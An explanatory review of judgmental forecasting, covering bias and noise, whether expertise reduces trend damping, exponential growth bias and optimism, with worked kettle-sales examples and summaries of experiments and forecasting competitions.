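# Does expertise reduce optimism, trend damping and other errors in judgmental forecasts?

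## Judgmental forecasts and the kinds of expertise

A judgmental forecast is one that a person makes by judgment, with or without a statistical forecast to start from. A shop manager makes one when she looks over last year's sales and writes down a figure for December, as does an economist who lowers a model's growth estimate by half a point. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have studied such forecasts for decades and have found recurring errors. For instance, people lean towards the outcomes they want and underestimate how strongly trends will continue. Whether experts are less prone to these errors than novices depends a good deal on what counts as an error and as expertise.

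### Where judgment enters

*Judgmental Forecasting*, a review chapter by Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock from about 2000, describes a range in how much forecasts depend on judgment. At one end there are no usable numbers and the forecaster has only an opinion. At the other, the forecast comes mostly from a model, and a person picks the model's variables or adjusts its output. Forecasting by judgment alone has become less common in companies. *Forecasting*, a review by eighty specialists (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), cites a 2015 survey in which judgment alone produced 15.6% of companies' forecasts and a mixture of statistics and judgment produced 55.6%.

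Researchers used to think that judgment made forecasts less accurate. By the time *Judgmental forecasting* (Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 25 years of work, most saw judgment as indispensable, though open to many biases. Forecasters need it because it can account for information missing from a model fitted to past sales, such as news of a strike next month. They use judgment in many fields. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues) presents 21 papers whose subjects include COVID-19 infections, elections, American growth rates, product demand and threats to humanity's survival.

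Forecasters also differ in the information they have. Some have only memory, like a football fan who has heard of Manchester United but not Burnley and so picks Manchester United to win. Others have a related variable, like a teacher who predicts an exam mark from attendance at revision classes. Others have past values of the variable they are forecasting, which is the usual set-up in experiments on trend damping and related errors.

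### A small series and its parts

In an invented example, Ines plans stock for a firm that sells electric kettles. The firm sold 98, 108, 110, 108, 112, 122, 128 and 126 kettles over eight months, and she has to forecast sales for the ninth.

The level of a series is the height around which its values currently lie, here in the high 120s. The trend is the steady movement of that level. The straight line that best fits the eight figures rises by 4 kettles a month, from 100 in the first month to 128 in the eighth. Trend extrapolation, a mechanical forecast that continues the measured trend unchanged, therefore gives 132 for month nine. Random variation is the difference between the actual figures and the line. For example, sales were 2 below the line in the first month and 4 above it in the second. A longer series might also show a seasonal pattern.

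Autocorrelation is the degree to which a value resembles the one before it, once trend is removed. When it is strongly positive, a month above the trend line tends to follow another month above the line, so a forecaster should adjust the next forecast in the direction of last month's departure from the line. The kettle figures have no autocorrelation, so the forecaster has no reason to go below 132 just because sales in month eight were 2 below the line.

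### Bias, noise and what nobody can predict

Suppose Ines forecasts 127 and the firm sells 135. Her miss of 8 mixes several things, and one month's result cannot separate them.

Bias is error that runs in a consistent direction. Added noise is random, uninformative variation that the forecaster introduces. For example, Ines might forecast 127 on Monday and 131 on Thursday from the same figures. The rest of the error comes from random variation in the sales themselves, which no forecaster with her information could have foreseen.

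Algebra makes the division exact. Call next month's sales Y and their expected value μ, which is 132 if the line is right. Call the forecast F, and let f be the average of the forecasts Ines would make if she met the same situation many times over. Then

F − Y = (F − f) + (f − μ) + (μ − Y)

The first bracket is her noise, the middle one her bias, and the last the luck of the month. Square both sides and take the average. The first and last brackets each average zero, and as long as her wobbling has nothing to do with next month's luck, all the cross-products vanish. What is left is

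E[(F − Y)²] = (f − μ)² + Var(F) + Var(Y)

or, in words, expected squared error equals squared bias plus the variance of the forecast plus the irreducible variance of the outcome. Say that Ines's forecasts average 128, which is 4 too low, and scatter around that average with a variance of 9. Kettle sales scatter around the line with a variance of about 13. Her expected squared error is then 16 + 9 + 13 = 38.

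Suppose the firm hires eight more planners just like her and averages the nine forecasts. If their noise is independent, its variance falls from 9 to 1, because positive and negative errors tend to cancel. The squared bias stays at 16, because each planner is still 4 too low on average. The total drops from 38 to 30, and adding more planners could never bring it below 29.

Noise is seldom fully independent, though. If any two planners' random errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they read the same trade press, averaging nine planners' forecasts lowers the variance only from 9 to 5. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes an extreme case in which nineteen forecasters submit the same number and a twentieth, equally skilled, submits a very different one. An average counts the information the nineteen share nineteen times, even if the twentieth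 knows something useful.

Evidence from real forecasts fits the arithmetic. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues compared ways of combining probability estimates from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens), also reduced bias and extracted more valid information. For this reason, *Partial Information Framework* (2015) suggests removing any bias from the forecasts before combining them.

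According to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of methods for combining forecasts, past literature suggests that experts forecast more accurately than novices, yet forecasts from large crowds of novices, combined by a simple rule, rival the combined forecasts of experts. The same arithmetic may explain this result, which would occur if novices' forecasts scattered more than experts' but their shared bias was no larger.

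### Four recurring errors

Four errors recur in studies of forecasts from time series. Optimism bias is shifting a forecast towards the outcome that the forecaster, or the role assigned to them, prefers. Added noise is random variation that the forecaster introduces. Spurious autocorrelation is persistence that a forecaster assumes in a series whose values are independent. Trend damping is forecasting a weaker trend than the data show, which makes forecasts too low for rising series and too high for falling ones. In *Individual differences in the susceptibility to forecasting biases*, De Baets and Vanderheyden (2021) looked for all four errors and found that all were prevalent.

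The four errors, all commonly called "biases", do not all add to the same term of the equation. Optimism and trend damping each push Ines's forecasts for a rising series in a consistent direction, so they add to squared bias. Added noise increases the variance. Spurious autocorrelation pulls her forecast down after a poor month and up after a good one. Over many months these pulls cancel and leave extra variance, but on any single occasion anyone who knew last month's figure could predict which way she would err.

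Calling 128 an error of 4 also assumes that 132 was the right expectation. If most households that want a new kettle have already bought one, growth will slow, and 128 may be the better forecast. Petropoulos and colleagues are reluctant to class either trend damping or assumed autocorrelation as a bias, because real trends tend to flatten and real series are more likely to contain modest autocorrelation than to be independent. A deviation from a statistical line is an error only if the line is the right benchmark. An experimenter who generated the series knows whether it is, but a firm selling kettles generally does not.

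### What "expert" can mean

Ines has planned kettle sales for fifteen years and knows which shops overorder, how long a kettle lasts and what a price rise does to sales. This is domain knowledge, or professional knowledge of the subject being forecast. She also knows that a supermarket chain will promote her kettles next month. This is contextual knowledge, or knowledge of the particular case that is not in the data series. People with one kind of knowledge usually have the other, but not always. A retail economist might not know about the promotion, and a temp might learn of it from an e-mail without knowing the trade.

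Contextual knowledge includes "broken-leg cues", forecasters' term, after the psychologist Paul Meehl, for unusual facts that matter a great deal to one prediction but aren't in any model. Onkal-Atay and colleagues found only a few studies that had controlled for contextual knowledge, including Sanders and Ritzman (1992). In those studies, contextual knowledge made judgmental forecasts more accurate.

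Ines has little technical knowledge, meaning knowledge of forecasting methods and statistics. She has never fitted a line to data and could not say what autocorrelation is. Her fifteen years of experience are not in themselves a skill. They could have taught her to forecast if she had compared her forecasts with the outcomes and changed her habits. Whether experience has this effect is an empirical question, for other kinds of forecasts as well as for kettles. Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether professional economic forecasters learn from their mistakes.

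Lastly, nobody has ever scored her forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein argue that expertise is distinct from forecasting skill, because a résumé is enough to identify an expert, but identifying a skilled forecaster requires a record of good results on scored forecasts.

They also used data from the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments on geopolitical questions and called the top 2% of forecasters each season superforecasters. For 515 participants, they split each person's questions at random into two halves and scored the forecasts by Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, adjusted for the difficulty of the question. Accuracy on one half had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy on the other. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.10 with scores on tests of political knowledge and 0.01 with holding an advanced degree. People's ratings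 of their own expertise were stable, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two halves, but had no relation to accuracy.

The participants had chosen to enter a forecasting tournament, so the sample probably included few people who knew nothing about politics, and a narrow range of knowledge lowers any correlation with it. Track records were also less stable than the figure of 0.74 implies, since forecasters' ranks had correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 from one season to the next. Even so, past accuracy predicted later accuracy far better than credentials did.

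In Ines's case, whether experts forecast better depends on the task and on what counts as expertise. She would probably forecast more accurately than a statistician in the month of the promotion. If both were given an unlabelled series, her knowledge of kettles would not help her, but the statistician's training might help a lot. Most studies that sort people by experience would count her as an expert, while a tournament organiser would not know how to classify her. Onkal-Atay and colleagues report that research on the quality of expert judgment has produced contradictory findings, possibly because methods and tasks differed. Differences in who qualified as an expert probably contributed too.

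### More accurate is not the same as less biased

Suppose that promotions become regular from month nine. In half of the months a chain promotes Ines's kettles and her sales run 10 above the line; in the other half it promotes a rival's and her sales run 10 below. Ines always hears in advance and allows for it correctly. She still damps the trend by 4 and her forecasts are as noisy as before, so her expected squared error is still 38. The statistician extrapolates the line perfectly but doesn't hear about the promotions. His forecasts have no bias on average and no noise, but the promotions add a variance of 100 to the existing 13, so his expected squared error is 113.

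Ines is much more accurate than the other forecaster, but also much more biased. Her contextual knowledge reduced the part of the outcome that she could not predict, but did not change how she handled the trend. "Irreducible" variance is therefore irreducible only relative to the information a forecaster has. Comparing the two on accuracy alone would correctly show that expertise helps, but would not show that it cures trend damping.

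Superforecasters owe much of their accuracy to low noise rather than to the removal of bias. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Barbara Mellers and Ville Satopää found noise to be a much bigger factor in accuracy than they had expected. They worked on *Bias, Information, Noise*, a statistical model that separates those three components in tournament forecasts. According to Good Judgment's *Want better forecasting?*, the superforecasters' greatest advantage over ordinary participants was lower noise, though they also had less bias and better information. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in that account, but its emphasis on noise matches the research it describes.

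Experts can also be less biased than novices and still have most of the bias. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) examined forecasts of the effects of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. The more experienced scientists overestimated the effects less than novices did. But even the most experienced still overestimated them, and their remaining bias was larger than the gap between them and the novices.

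## Trend damping

Ines's forecast of 128 kettles for month nine was 4 below her trend line, but we can't tell from one forecast whether she damped the trend. Suppose she also forecasts months ten and eleven, for which the line gives 136 and 140. If she forecasts 128, 132 and 136, she is 4 below the line every month, so her forecasts start lower but grow as fast as the line. If she forecasts 131, 134 and 137, she is 1 below the line, then 2, then 3. The gap widens because she expects sales to grow by 3 kettles a month instead of 4, which is trend damping. At that rate, her forecast for a year from now would be 12 kettles below the line.

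Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, apply the same test. They measure how far forecasts lie from the trend line at each horizon (the number of periods ahead) and call the gap damping only if it grows with the horizon. They treat a constant gap as a separate phenomenon with its own causes.

Eggleton reported damping as early as 1982 and, according to Harvey and Reimers, found more of it in noisy series than in smooth ones. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 MBA students 18 series, which combined three kinds of trend, three amounts of randomness and two ways of drawing the graph. They compared the students' forecasts and confidence intervals with those from simple regression, which fits a straight line and extends it. The students' forecasts were below the regression line when the trend was rising and above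 it when the trend was falling. Randomness made no significant difference to how far their forecasts departed from regression, which is hard to reconcile with Eggleton's result. Noisier series have a wider range of plausible outcomes and so need much wider confidence intervals, but the students allowed too little for the randomness.

### Three explanations

For a long time, the usual explanation for trend damping was under-adjustment. Hogarth and Makridakis argued in 1981 that forecasters use the same mental shortcuts that Tversky and Kahneman had described in other judgments. One is anchoring and adjustment, in which a person starts from a convenient number and usually doesn't move far enough from it. A forecaster predicting growing sales would start from last month's figure or, in another version of the explanation, from the average of the whole series, and add too little for growth. Either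 way, the forecasts would rise too slowly.

Another possibility is that the experiments themselves created the effect. Most of them showed each participant a mixture of rising and falling series. If people drift towards the average trend of everything they have seen in the session, and that average is close to flat, they will forecast too low for the rising series and too high for the falling ones. Such drift can be quite sensible. Someone unsure how steep a trend is can reduce expected error by forecasting with a weighted average,

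forecast slope = w × (slope as it appears in this series) + (1 − w) × (average slope of other series)

where w falls as the series gets noisier. But if this were the whole story, damping would tell us about the design of experiments and little about forecasters outside them.

Harvey and Reimers favour a third account, adaptation. The formula is the same, but the "other series" are all those a person has met in life. Growth in the world tends to slow. A population with plenty of food grows almost exponentially, then runs short and levels off. The simplest equation for this is logistic growth,

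dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/K)

where y is the size of the population, r its initial growth rate and K the most that the environment can support. While y is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. Growth is fastest when y reaches half of K, and after that it dwindles to nothing. Harvey and Reimers cite S-shaped growth of this sort in tumours, energy use, the spread of technologies and charitable donations after disasters. People who have lived among such curves would have reason to expect a steep trend to ease off.

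All three accounts imply that people will damp steep trends, but they differ on shallow ones. People who adjust too little from the last data point will damp a shallow trend less than a steep one, but will never forecast a steeper trend than the data show. Those who lean towards a typical slope will forecast a steeper trend than the data show whenever the series is flatter than typical. Harvey and Reimers call this anti-damping, and nobody had previously demonstrated it in forecasts from noisy series.

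### Curves of different shapes

The first experiment ran online, with volunteers who found it through web searches and lists of psychology studies. Each volunteer played an adviser to a company and saw 20 graphs in turn, each showing 50 past sales figures. They clicked on the graph to forecast the next eight, then saw the actual values and a score. The researchers received 793 sets of data and kept 662 after removing repeat participants and anyone who made outlying forecasts.

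The height of each curve, in pixels, followed the formula

y = 50 + 300 × (x/50)^k

with random noise on top. The exponent k sets the shape: growth slows if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and speeds up if k is above 1. Whatever the value of k, the curve reaches a height of 350 at the fiftieth observation. One group saw mostly gentle curves, with k at 0.2, 0.4, 1, 1.5 and 2. The other saw only accelerating ones, with k at 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2 and 2.25. The curves for 1.5 and 2 appeared in both groups, so the researchers could compare forecasts for identical curves in different company.

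People in both groups damped the curves with k of 1.5 or more. People anti-damped the two slowing curves (k of 0.2 and 0.4). When noise was low, the steeper group anti-damped the curve with k of 1.25 even though it was accelerating, presumably because it was the gentlest curve they saw. More noise strengthened both damping and anti-damping. The steeper group made higher forecasts for the curves that both groups saw, and the difference widened with the forecast horizon.

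### Straight lines

The second experiment replaced the curves with straight lines. It also addressed economists' frequent complaint that unpaid participants in psychology experiments don't try very hard. A lazy participant here might just average the lines seen so far. Harvey and Reimers recruited 299 British participants and kept 243 of them. They paid each participant about a dollar, paid the most accurate tenth double, and gave the best performer a bonus of ten times the basic payment.

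Half of the design used a shallow set of lines, with slopes from 0.6 to 3.8 pixels per period, and the other half a steep set, from 3.0 to 6.2. Two lines appeared in both. The researchers fitted a line to each person's eight forecasts and averaged the slopes:

| True slope | Shallow set, low noise | Shallow set, high noise | Steep set, low noise | Steep set, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 | – | – |
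| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 | – | – |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 | – | – |
| 3.0 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | – | – | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | – | – | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | – | – | 5.42 | 4.89 |

Under-adjustment cannot fully explain the top row. When the line rose by 0.6 and the noise was high, people forecast a rise of 1.20, twice the true slope. If they had moved too little from the last data point, they would have forecast a rise smaller than 0.6. One could say that people adjust too much on some occasions and too little on others, but that explanation would predict nothing until someone specified when each happens.

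The weighted average fits much better. The shallow set has an average slope of 2.2. With a weight of 0.6 on the line in view and 0.4 on that average, the formula gives 1.24 for the shallowest line and 3.16 for the steepest, close to the participants' averages of 1.20 and 3.15 under high noise.

The same weights fit the steep set badly, though. Its average slope is 4.6, so the formula gives 5.56 for the steepest line, but participants forecast only 4.89. When noise was low, they also damped the middle line of that set, forecasting 4.15 instead of 4.6. Drift towards the session average cannot explain this, because the line's slope was equal to that average. Participants seem to have arrived expecting something flatter, as we would expect from adaptation, though under-adjustment would also lower all the forecasts in the steep set.

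### One series each

If damping comes only from the other series in the session, people who see a single series should not damp at all. Harvey and Reimers tested this in their third experiment. Each participant saw one graph and made eight forecasts for about 25 cents and the chance of a bonus. The trend slowed (k = 0.2), was linear or accelerated (k = 1.5), and it went up or down with low or high noise. The researchers also labelled some series profits and others losses, which is relevant to optimism. After exclusions, 339 participants had seen slowing trends, 309 linear trends and 317 accelerating trends.

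Participants damped the straight lines and the accelerating curves by at least as much as in the first experiment, though this comparison is informal. The mixture of series in a session therefore cannot fully explain damping. Participants also anti-damped the slowing curves, but this result is much weaker. About a quarter of the original participants had made at least one forecast far enough from the rest to count as an outlier. With all 450 people in the slowing condition included, anti-damping was not significant. It remained non-significant when the researchers removed only the most extreme forecasters (p = 0.12) and just reached significance under a somewhat stricter rule (p = 0.048). Damping of the other two shapes held under every rule they used.

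That fragility matters because people might always adjust too little from the last data point and, when they have seen other series, also drift towards the average of those series. Under-adjustment would then make them damp the trend in a single series, and drift would make them anti-damp shallow lines in a long session. This combination fits the first two experiments and most of the third. It fails to explain only the anti-damping by people who have seen no other series, and that result depends on which outliers are removed. Harvey and Reimers have shown that neither under-adjustment nor the experimental context is sufficient alone, but their case against a combination of the two is weaker.

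Some evidence from outside their laboratory supports adaptation. As they recount, Keren asked people in Canada and Israel in 1983 to forecast food prices from tables covering the previous four years, in which prices rose exponentially. Both groups damped the trend, but the Israelis damped it much less, which Keren attributed to their having lived through faster food inflation. Canadians and Israelis differ in other ways, but this result is what one would expect if forecasters draw on trends they have experienced. A general tendency to stop adjusting too soon offers no obvious reason for the difference.

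It is still an open question whether that history is specific to a subject. A person used to steep growth in one market might expect it everywhere, or only in that market. If expectations are specific, people with long experience of a field would expect a different typical slope in its series than newcomers do, which could make their damping better or worse depending on whether the field has changed.

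### Whether damping is a mistake

Damping was an error in these experiments because the computer continued the same curve through all eight forecast periods. But Lawrence and Makridakis thought that, for real series, damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense".

Statisticians have a way to check. Exponential smoothing is a family of forecasting methods that update estimates of a series' level and slope as each new figure arrives, with more weight on recent figures. The standard version for a trend, Holt's method, continues the latest slope in a straight line. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping parameter, φ (phi), usually between 0 and 1:

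forecast h periods ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × slope

When φ is 1, each term in the bracket is 1 and the forecast is the ordinary straight line. When φ is 0, the forecast is flat. When φ is between 0 and 1, each step adds less than the one before.

Take a level of 100, a slope of 5 and a φ of 0.9. One period ahead, the damped forecast is 104.5 and the undamped one 105, which is hardly worth arguing about. Eight periods ahead the bracket comes to

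0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … + 0.430 ≈ 5.126

and 5.126 × 5 is about 25.6. The damped forecast is therefore about 125.6, against 140 for the straight line. However far ahead one goes, the damped forecast never passes 145, since the bracket can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Damping can be justified even when a series' trend doesn't flatten gradually. In one of the models that *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) offers as a justification, the trend is a straight line until it stops abruptly at a random time. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each period, the chance that it is still running after i periods is 0.9^i. Adding up those chances over the next eight periods gives 5.126 expected periods of growth. The damped forecast is the average of many possible futures, and in most of them the trend stops abruptly at some point. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner,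 2015) uses the same reasoning to interpret φ as a measure of risk. At 0.9 a trend lasts another 9 periods on average, and at 0.5 it lasts only one, so extrapolating it would be foolish.

The evidence that damping helps comes largely from forecasting competitions, in which researchers test many methods on the same real series and score them on later values that the methods have not seen. The first Makridakis competition, M1, had 1,001 series, including company sales, industry sales, economic indicators and population figures. Gardner and McKenzie ran Holt's method on all of them with and without damping. The average error one period ahead was 8.3% of the actual value with damping and 8.7% without. Eight periods ahead, it was 17.7% with damping and 20.0% without. Eighteen periods ahead, it was 21.7% with damping and 24.8% without, based only on monthly series.

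Most of this gain came from a minority of series in which the straight line far overshot what happened and damping reduced the error. For a typical series, damping made little difference. Averaged over all horizons, it cut the mean error from 18.1% to 16.2% but the median error only from 8.8% to 8.4%, and at four and six periods ahead the straight line had a slightly lower median error.

The third competition, M3, had 3,003 series. Harvey and Reimers report that a comparison there again favoured damping at longer horizons. When Gardner and McKenzie fitted their model to the M3 series in 2009, the best-fitting version included damping in 84% of them, or in 70% with a different way of choosing starting values. These percentages measure how well the model matched past data, so they are weaker evidence than errors on later values. A method called Theta forecast the M3 series more accurately than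 the damped trend, but it also reduces trends severely. According to Gardner, other researchers later showed that Theta is equivalent to simple smoothing plus a steady growth of half the slope of a line fitted to the data.

Gardner helped invent the damped trend and has recommended it for decades, so one might discount his enthusiasm a little. He wanted it for his work on US Navy inventory in the 1980s, where over-forecasting demand for spare parts led to excess stock. A linear trend consistently overestimated demand and would have filled the warehouses with far too much stock. Compared with the Navy's existing method, which assumed no trend, the damped trend allowed the Navy to cut its inventory investment by 7%, or $30 million.

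None of this shows that people damp by the right amount. When noise was high, Harvey and Reimers's participants forecast a slope of 4.89 for the steepest line, 79% of its true slope of 6.2. A damped trend with a φ of about 0.95 would have a similar average slope over eight periods. That is mild compared with M3, where Gardner found that damping was strong enough to make the forecast trend negligible in about half of the damped series. But those series were often erratic, whereas the experiment's lines were easy to see through the noise, and a statistical method would have damped them very little. People's forecasts also followed roughly straight lines with a lower slope instead of flattening gradually, so they lost some accuracy at short horizons, where statistical damping changes the forecast very little.

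Anti-damping has no comparable support. Gardner and McKenzie never let φ rise above 1 in these tests because they considered exponential trends dangerous in an automatic system, so their results don't show whether steepening a shallow trend would improve forecasts. The weighted-average argument suggests that it sometimes would, if series of that kind usually grow faster than the one being forecast.

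### Series that damping would hurt

A policy that works on average over a thousand series can be poor for a particular series. If the trend in the worked example continues at 5 a period, the damped forecast for the eighth period is too low by more than 14. Gardner accepts that the damped trend may under-forecast strongly trending series.

A commercial system in M1, FORSYS, damped the trend in every series, and damped it more when the noise was greater. Its median error was among the best, but its mean error was not, because it made some extremely large errors, and its long-range forecasts were well below the data when a series had a strong trend. Gardner and McKenzie's method could leave a trend undamped. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly series had strong trends. The method damped only about 20% of the yearly series, and was about as accurate on them as a straight-line forecast.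 It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were erratic, and improved accuracy there.

M3 had a similar pattern. With the starting values that led to damping in 84% of all series, the fitted trend was undamped in 29% of the yearly series but only 5% of the monthly ones. This is probably partly because annual figures average out much of the short-term disturbance.

A strong trend in past data is one reason not to damp. Another is knowing that the cause of the growth will last through the forecast period. Gardner gives an example from his work for airlines, forecasting how many frequent-flyer miles customers will redeem. Mergers and rule changes often left him with less relevant history than the period he had to forecast. Some researchers advise damping the trend towards zero in that situation, but Gardner considers this too cautious because he had strong reasons,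 which he could not have got from the series, to expect growth throughout. Contextual knowledge of this kind can show whether damping is prudent or would make the forecast too low.

On the other side, Gardner cites *Megamistakes*, a 1989 book by Stephen Schnaars that reviewed thirty years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Schnaars found that the forecasts were mostly too high, with the largest errors in those based on accelerating growth. He advised readers to damp any trend they are given.

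### Exponential growth bias

People also underestimate compound growth, usually by treating it as closer to linear than it is. This error, called exponential growth bias, overlaps with trend damping, since someone who forecasts an exponential series too low shows both. But the two are different, because Harvey and Reimers's participants damped linear trends, which someone whose only error was to treat all growth as linear would have forecast correctly.

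In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a series that multiplied by e, or about 2.72, every year and asked for its value in the tenth year. Exponential extrapolation gives e^10, about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half of that.

They extrapolated as if applying a constant growth factor that was too small, according to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the true series multiplies by e^b each period, people continue it as though it multiplied by α × e^(βb), where β is the share of the exponent they take into account and α is 1 or a little more. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put β at about 0.20 for most people when the series appeared as numbers and only 0.04 when it appeared as a graph.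 With b and α both at 1 and β at 0.20, a person treats growth of 172% a period as growth of 22%. Over five periods, the true series grows about 148-fold and the imagined one less than threefold. Raising α to 1.2 brings the imagined growth to nearly sevenfold, because α compounds too.

People also misjudge growth that has already happened. Harvey and Reimers' defence of damping doesn't cover this error, though it could cover the participants above, since nothing goes on multiplying by 2.72 for long. In March 2020 Lammers and colleagues asked participants how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*). The average answers formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%.

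Knowing about exponential growth bias does not seem to prevent it, even when the question states the growth rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) told one group that infections grew by 26% a day and asked for an intuitive estimate of the eventual number. The right answer was about 999,000, but the median estimate was 15,000, and 90% of the group showed the bias. Another group received nearly the same information as a doubling time of three days. Their median estimate was 256,000, about 17 times as high, and 67% showed the bias. Schonger and Sele describe their sample as highly educated and aware of exponential growth bias.

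Evidence on mathematical training is mixed. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that neither mathematical sophistication nor experience with growth processes made a difference, while Ciccione and colleagues found in 2022 that people with more mathematical knowledge underestimated growth less. Both studies relied on people's own reports of their mathematical background. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) instead compared 47 students of foreign languages, who took no mathematics at university, with 48 students of computer science, who took a good deal. The students read graphs of invented COVID-19 cases in three countries and then predicted how one outbreak would develop. The two groups did not differ significantly at first, but the computer science students improved more after a short lesson.

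The study split 95 students between two kinds of graph, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The kind of graph did have a clear effect. When students were asked which country's path an outbreak would follow, 60% chose correctly from an ordinary scale and 96% from a logarithmic one, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, likewise found predictions close to the true values on logarithmic scales and the worst underestimates on ordinary ones. In the Vilnius study, however, only 42% could correctly read a single day's cases from the logarithmic graph, compared with 86% from the ordinary one.

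Most of these tasks required an estimate by eye or intuition. Anyone with a calculator can get the right answer by multiplying by 1.26 thirty times. Mathematical training may therefore help more by teaching people when to distrust their intuition about compound growth and calculate instead than by improving that intuition.

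## Optimism

Optimism bias depends on what a series measures, but trend damping does not. Suppose Ines forecasts 140 kettles for month nine, 8 above her trend line. She may be hoping for a good month, but she may also have misread the graph or counted on a promotion that the supermarket then cancelled. We can't tell which from the forecast alone. Optimism bias is a shift towards a preferred outcome, so we can detect it by changing which outcome she prefers while keeping the figures the same. If the same eight figures counted faulty kettles that customers had returned, Ines would lower her forecast for month nine if she were optimistic, but would still forecast 140 if she had misread the graph.

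### One series, two labels

In their third experiment, Harvey and Reimers told some participants that a graph showed a company's profits and others that it showed a company's losses. They then measured how far forecasts lay above or below the trend line, averaging over rising and falling series so that damping would largely cancel out. Forecasts of profits were on average 0.36 pixels above the line, and forecasts of losses were 2.10 pixels below it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003) and grew with the forecast horizon.

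The gap was also small. It was about 2.5 pixels on series that covered a range of 300, which is less than half the 6 pixels that the straight lines moved each period. The test statistic implies that the label explained about 1% of the variation in forecasts that remained after allowing for the slope and noise of the series. But participants had no stake in the invented company and the researchers rewarded accuracy, so someone whose job depends on the profits might shift their forecasts much further.

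The instructions described the profit-making company as successful and the other as loss-making. These labels could have influenced forecasts, but they probably don't explain the result. Participants who assumed that successful companies keep succeeding and failing ones keep failing would have forecast higher losses, not lower ones.

### What else could shift a forecast

Participants may instead have expected managers to act. In a laboratory experiment, O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1997, *Going up–going down*) found that people tend to expect falling series to reverse, and are significantly less inclined to expect this of rising ones. Most experiments on trends have used quantities such as sales and profits, for which a fall is bad news. Someone who sees sales falling may reasonably think the firm will cut prices or advertise.

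Relabelling the series doesn't rule out the possibility that people expect managers to act, because managers would also try to stop rising losses. Harvey and Reimers propose repeating the comparison with quantities that nobody controls, such as volcanic eruptions. If people still shifted their forecasts towards the better outcome, expected action couldn't explain it. A neutral label would also help, because rising profits don't need correcting. People who only expect corrective action should forecast rising profits as they would a series with a neutral label, while optimists should forecast them higher. For now, Harvey and Reimers think optimism has slightly more support, because in earlier experiments they found a similar difference between profit and loss labels in series that had no trend to reverse.

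Incentives can also lead people to give favourable forecasts when they privately expect something worse. In *Practices and Attitudes of Swiss Stakeholders Regarding Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trial Funding Acquisition*, people involved in running and funding trials reported that many investigators deliberately underestimate their budgets to improve their chances of funding. They work out what a funder might pay instead of what the trial will cost. One sponsor had stopped letting investigators calculate their own budgets. One could distinguish this from optimism by asking the investigators for a second, anonymous estimate and paying them for accuracy. The second estimate would be higher if the first was deliberately low, and unchanged if the investigator was optimistic.

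People may also record a plan or target as a forecast. If Ines's firm wants to sell 140 kettles and she enters 140 in the forecast column, she has recorded the firm's target and may not expect the firm to reach it. The remedy is to ask for the target and the forecast separately, or to ask how likely she thinks the firm is to reach the target. If she answers 20%, her entry of 140 isn't evidence of optimism.

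Finally, a forecaster with no preferred outcome may still be too optimistic because the evidence is unrepresentative. An investigator interviewed for *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research* described a family doctor with an interest in back pain who sees up to three such patients a week and multiplies by five to estimate fifteen for the whole practice. But patients with back pain seek out that doctor, and the other partners see perhaps one a week each, so the true figure is about seven. According to *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, people who misjudge how long a task will take often blame their optimism, when the cause may be a distorted memory of how long similar tasks took. If so, showing them records of past tasks should correct the estimate, whereas an error caused by a strong preference for finishing early might persist.

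### Financial analysts

Analysts at banks and brokerage houses publish forecasts of companies' earnings and share prices, so researchers have a long record to compare with outcomes. On average, these forecasts are too high. *The Excess Returns of "Quality" Stocks* (2016) examined analysts' forecasts of share prices a year ahead, using data from 2003 to 2012. The mean error was roughly +8% and the median roughly +6%. Part of the average error may reflect the crash of 2008, which hit nearly all shares at once, rather than optimism.

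Analysts' earnings forecasts are also too high, and *Man vs. Machine Learning* (Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2020) found that this bias increased with the forecast horizon. The paper measured the bias against a machine-learning forecast designed to be unbiased, so that not every disappointing year counted as an error by the analysts. Despite this bias, the analysts did better than commonly used linear models of earnings.

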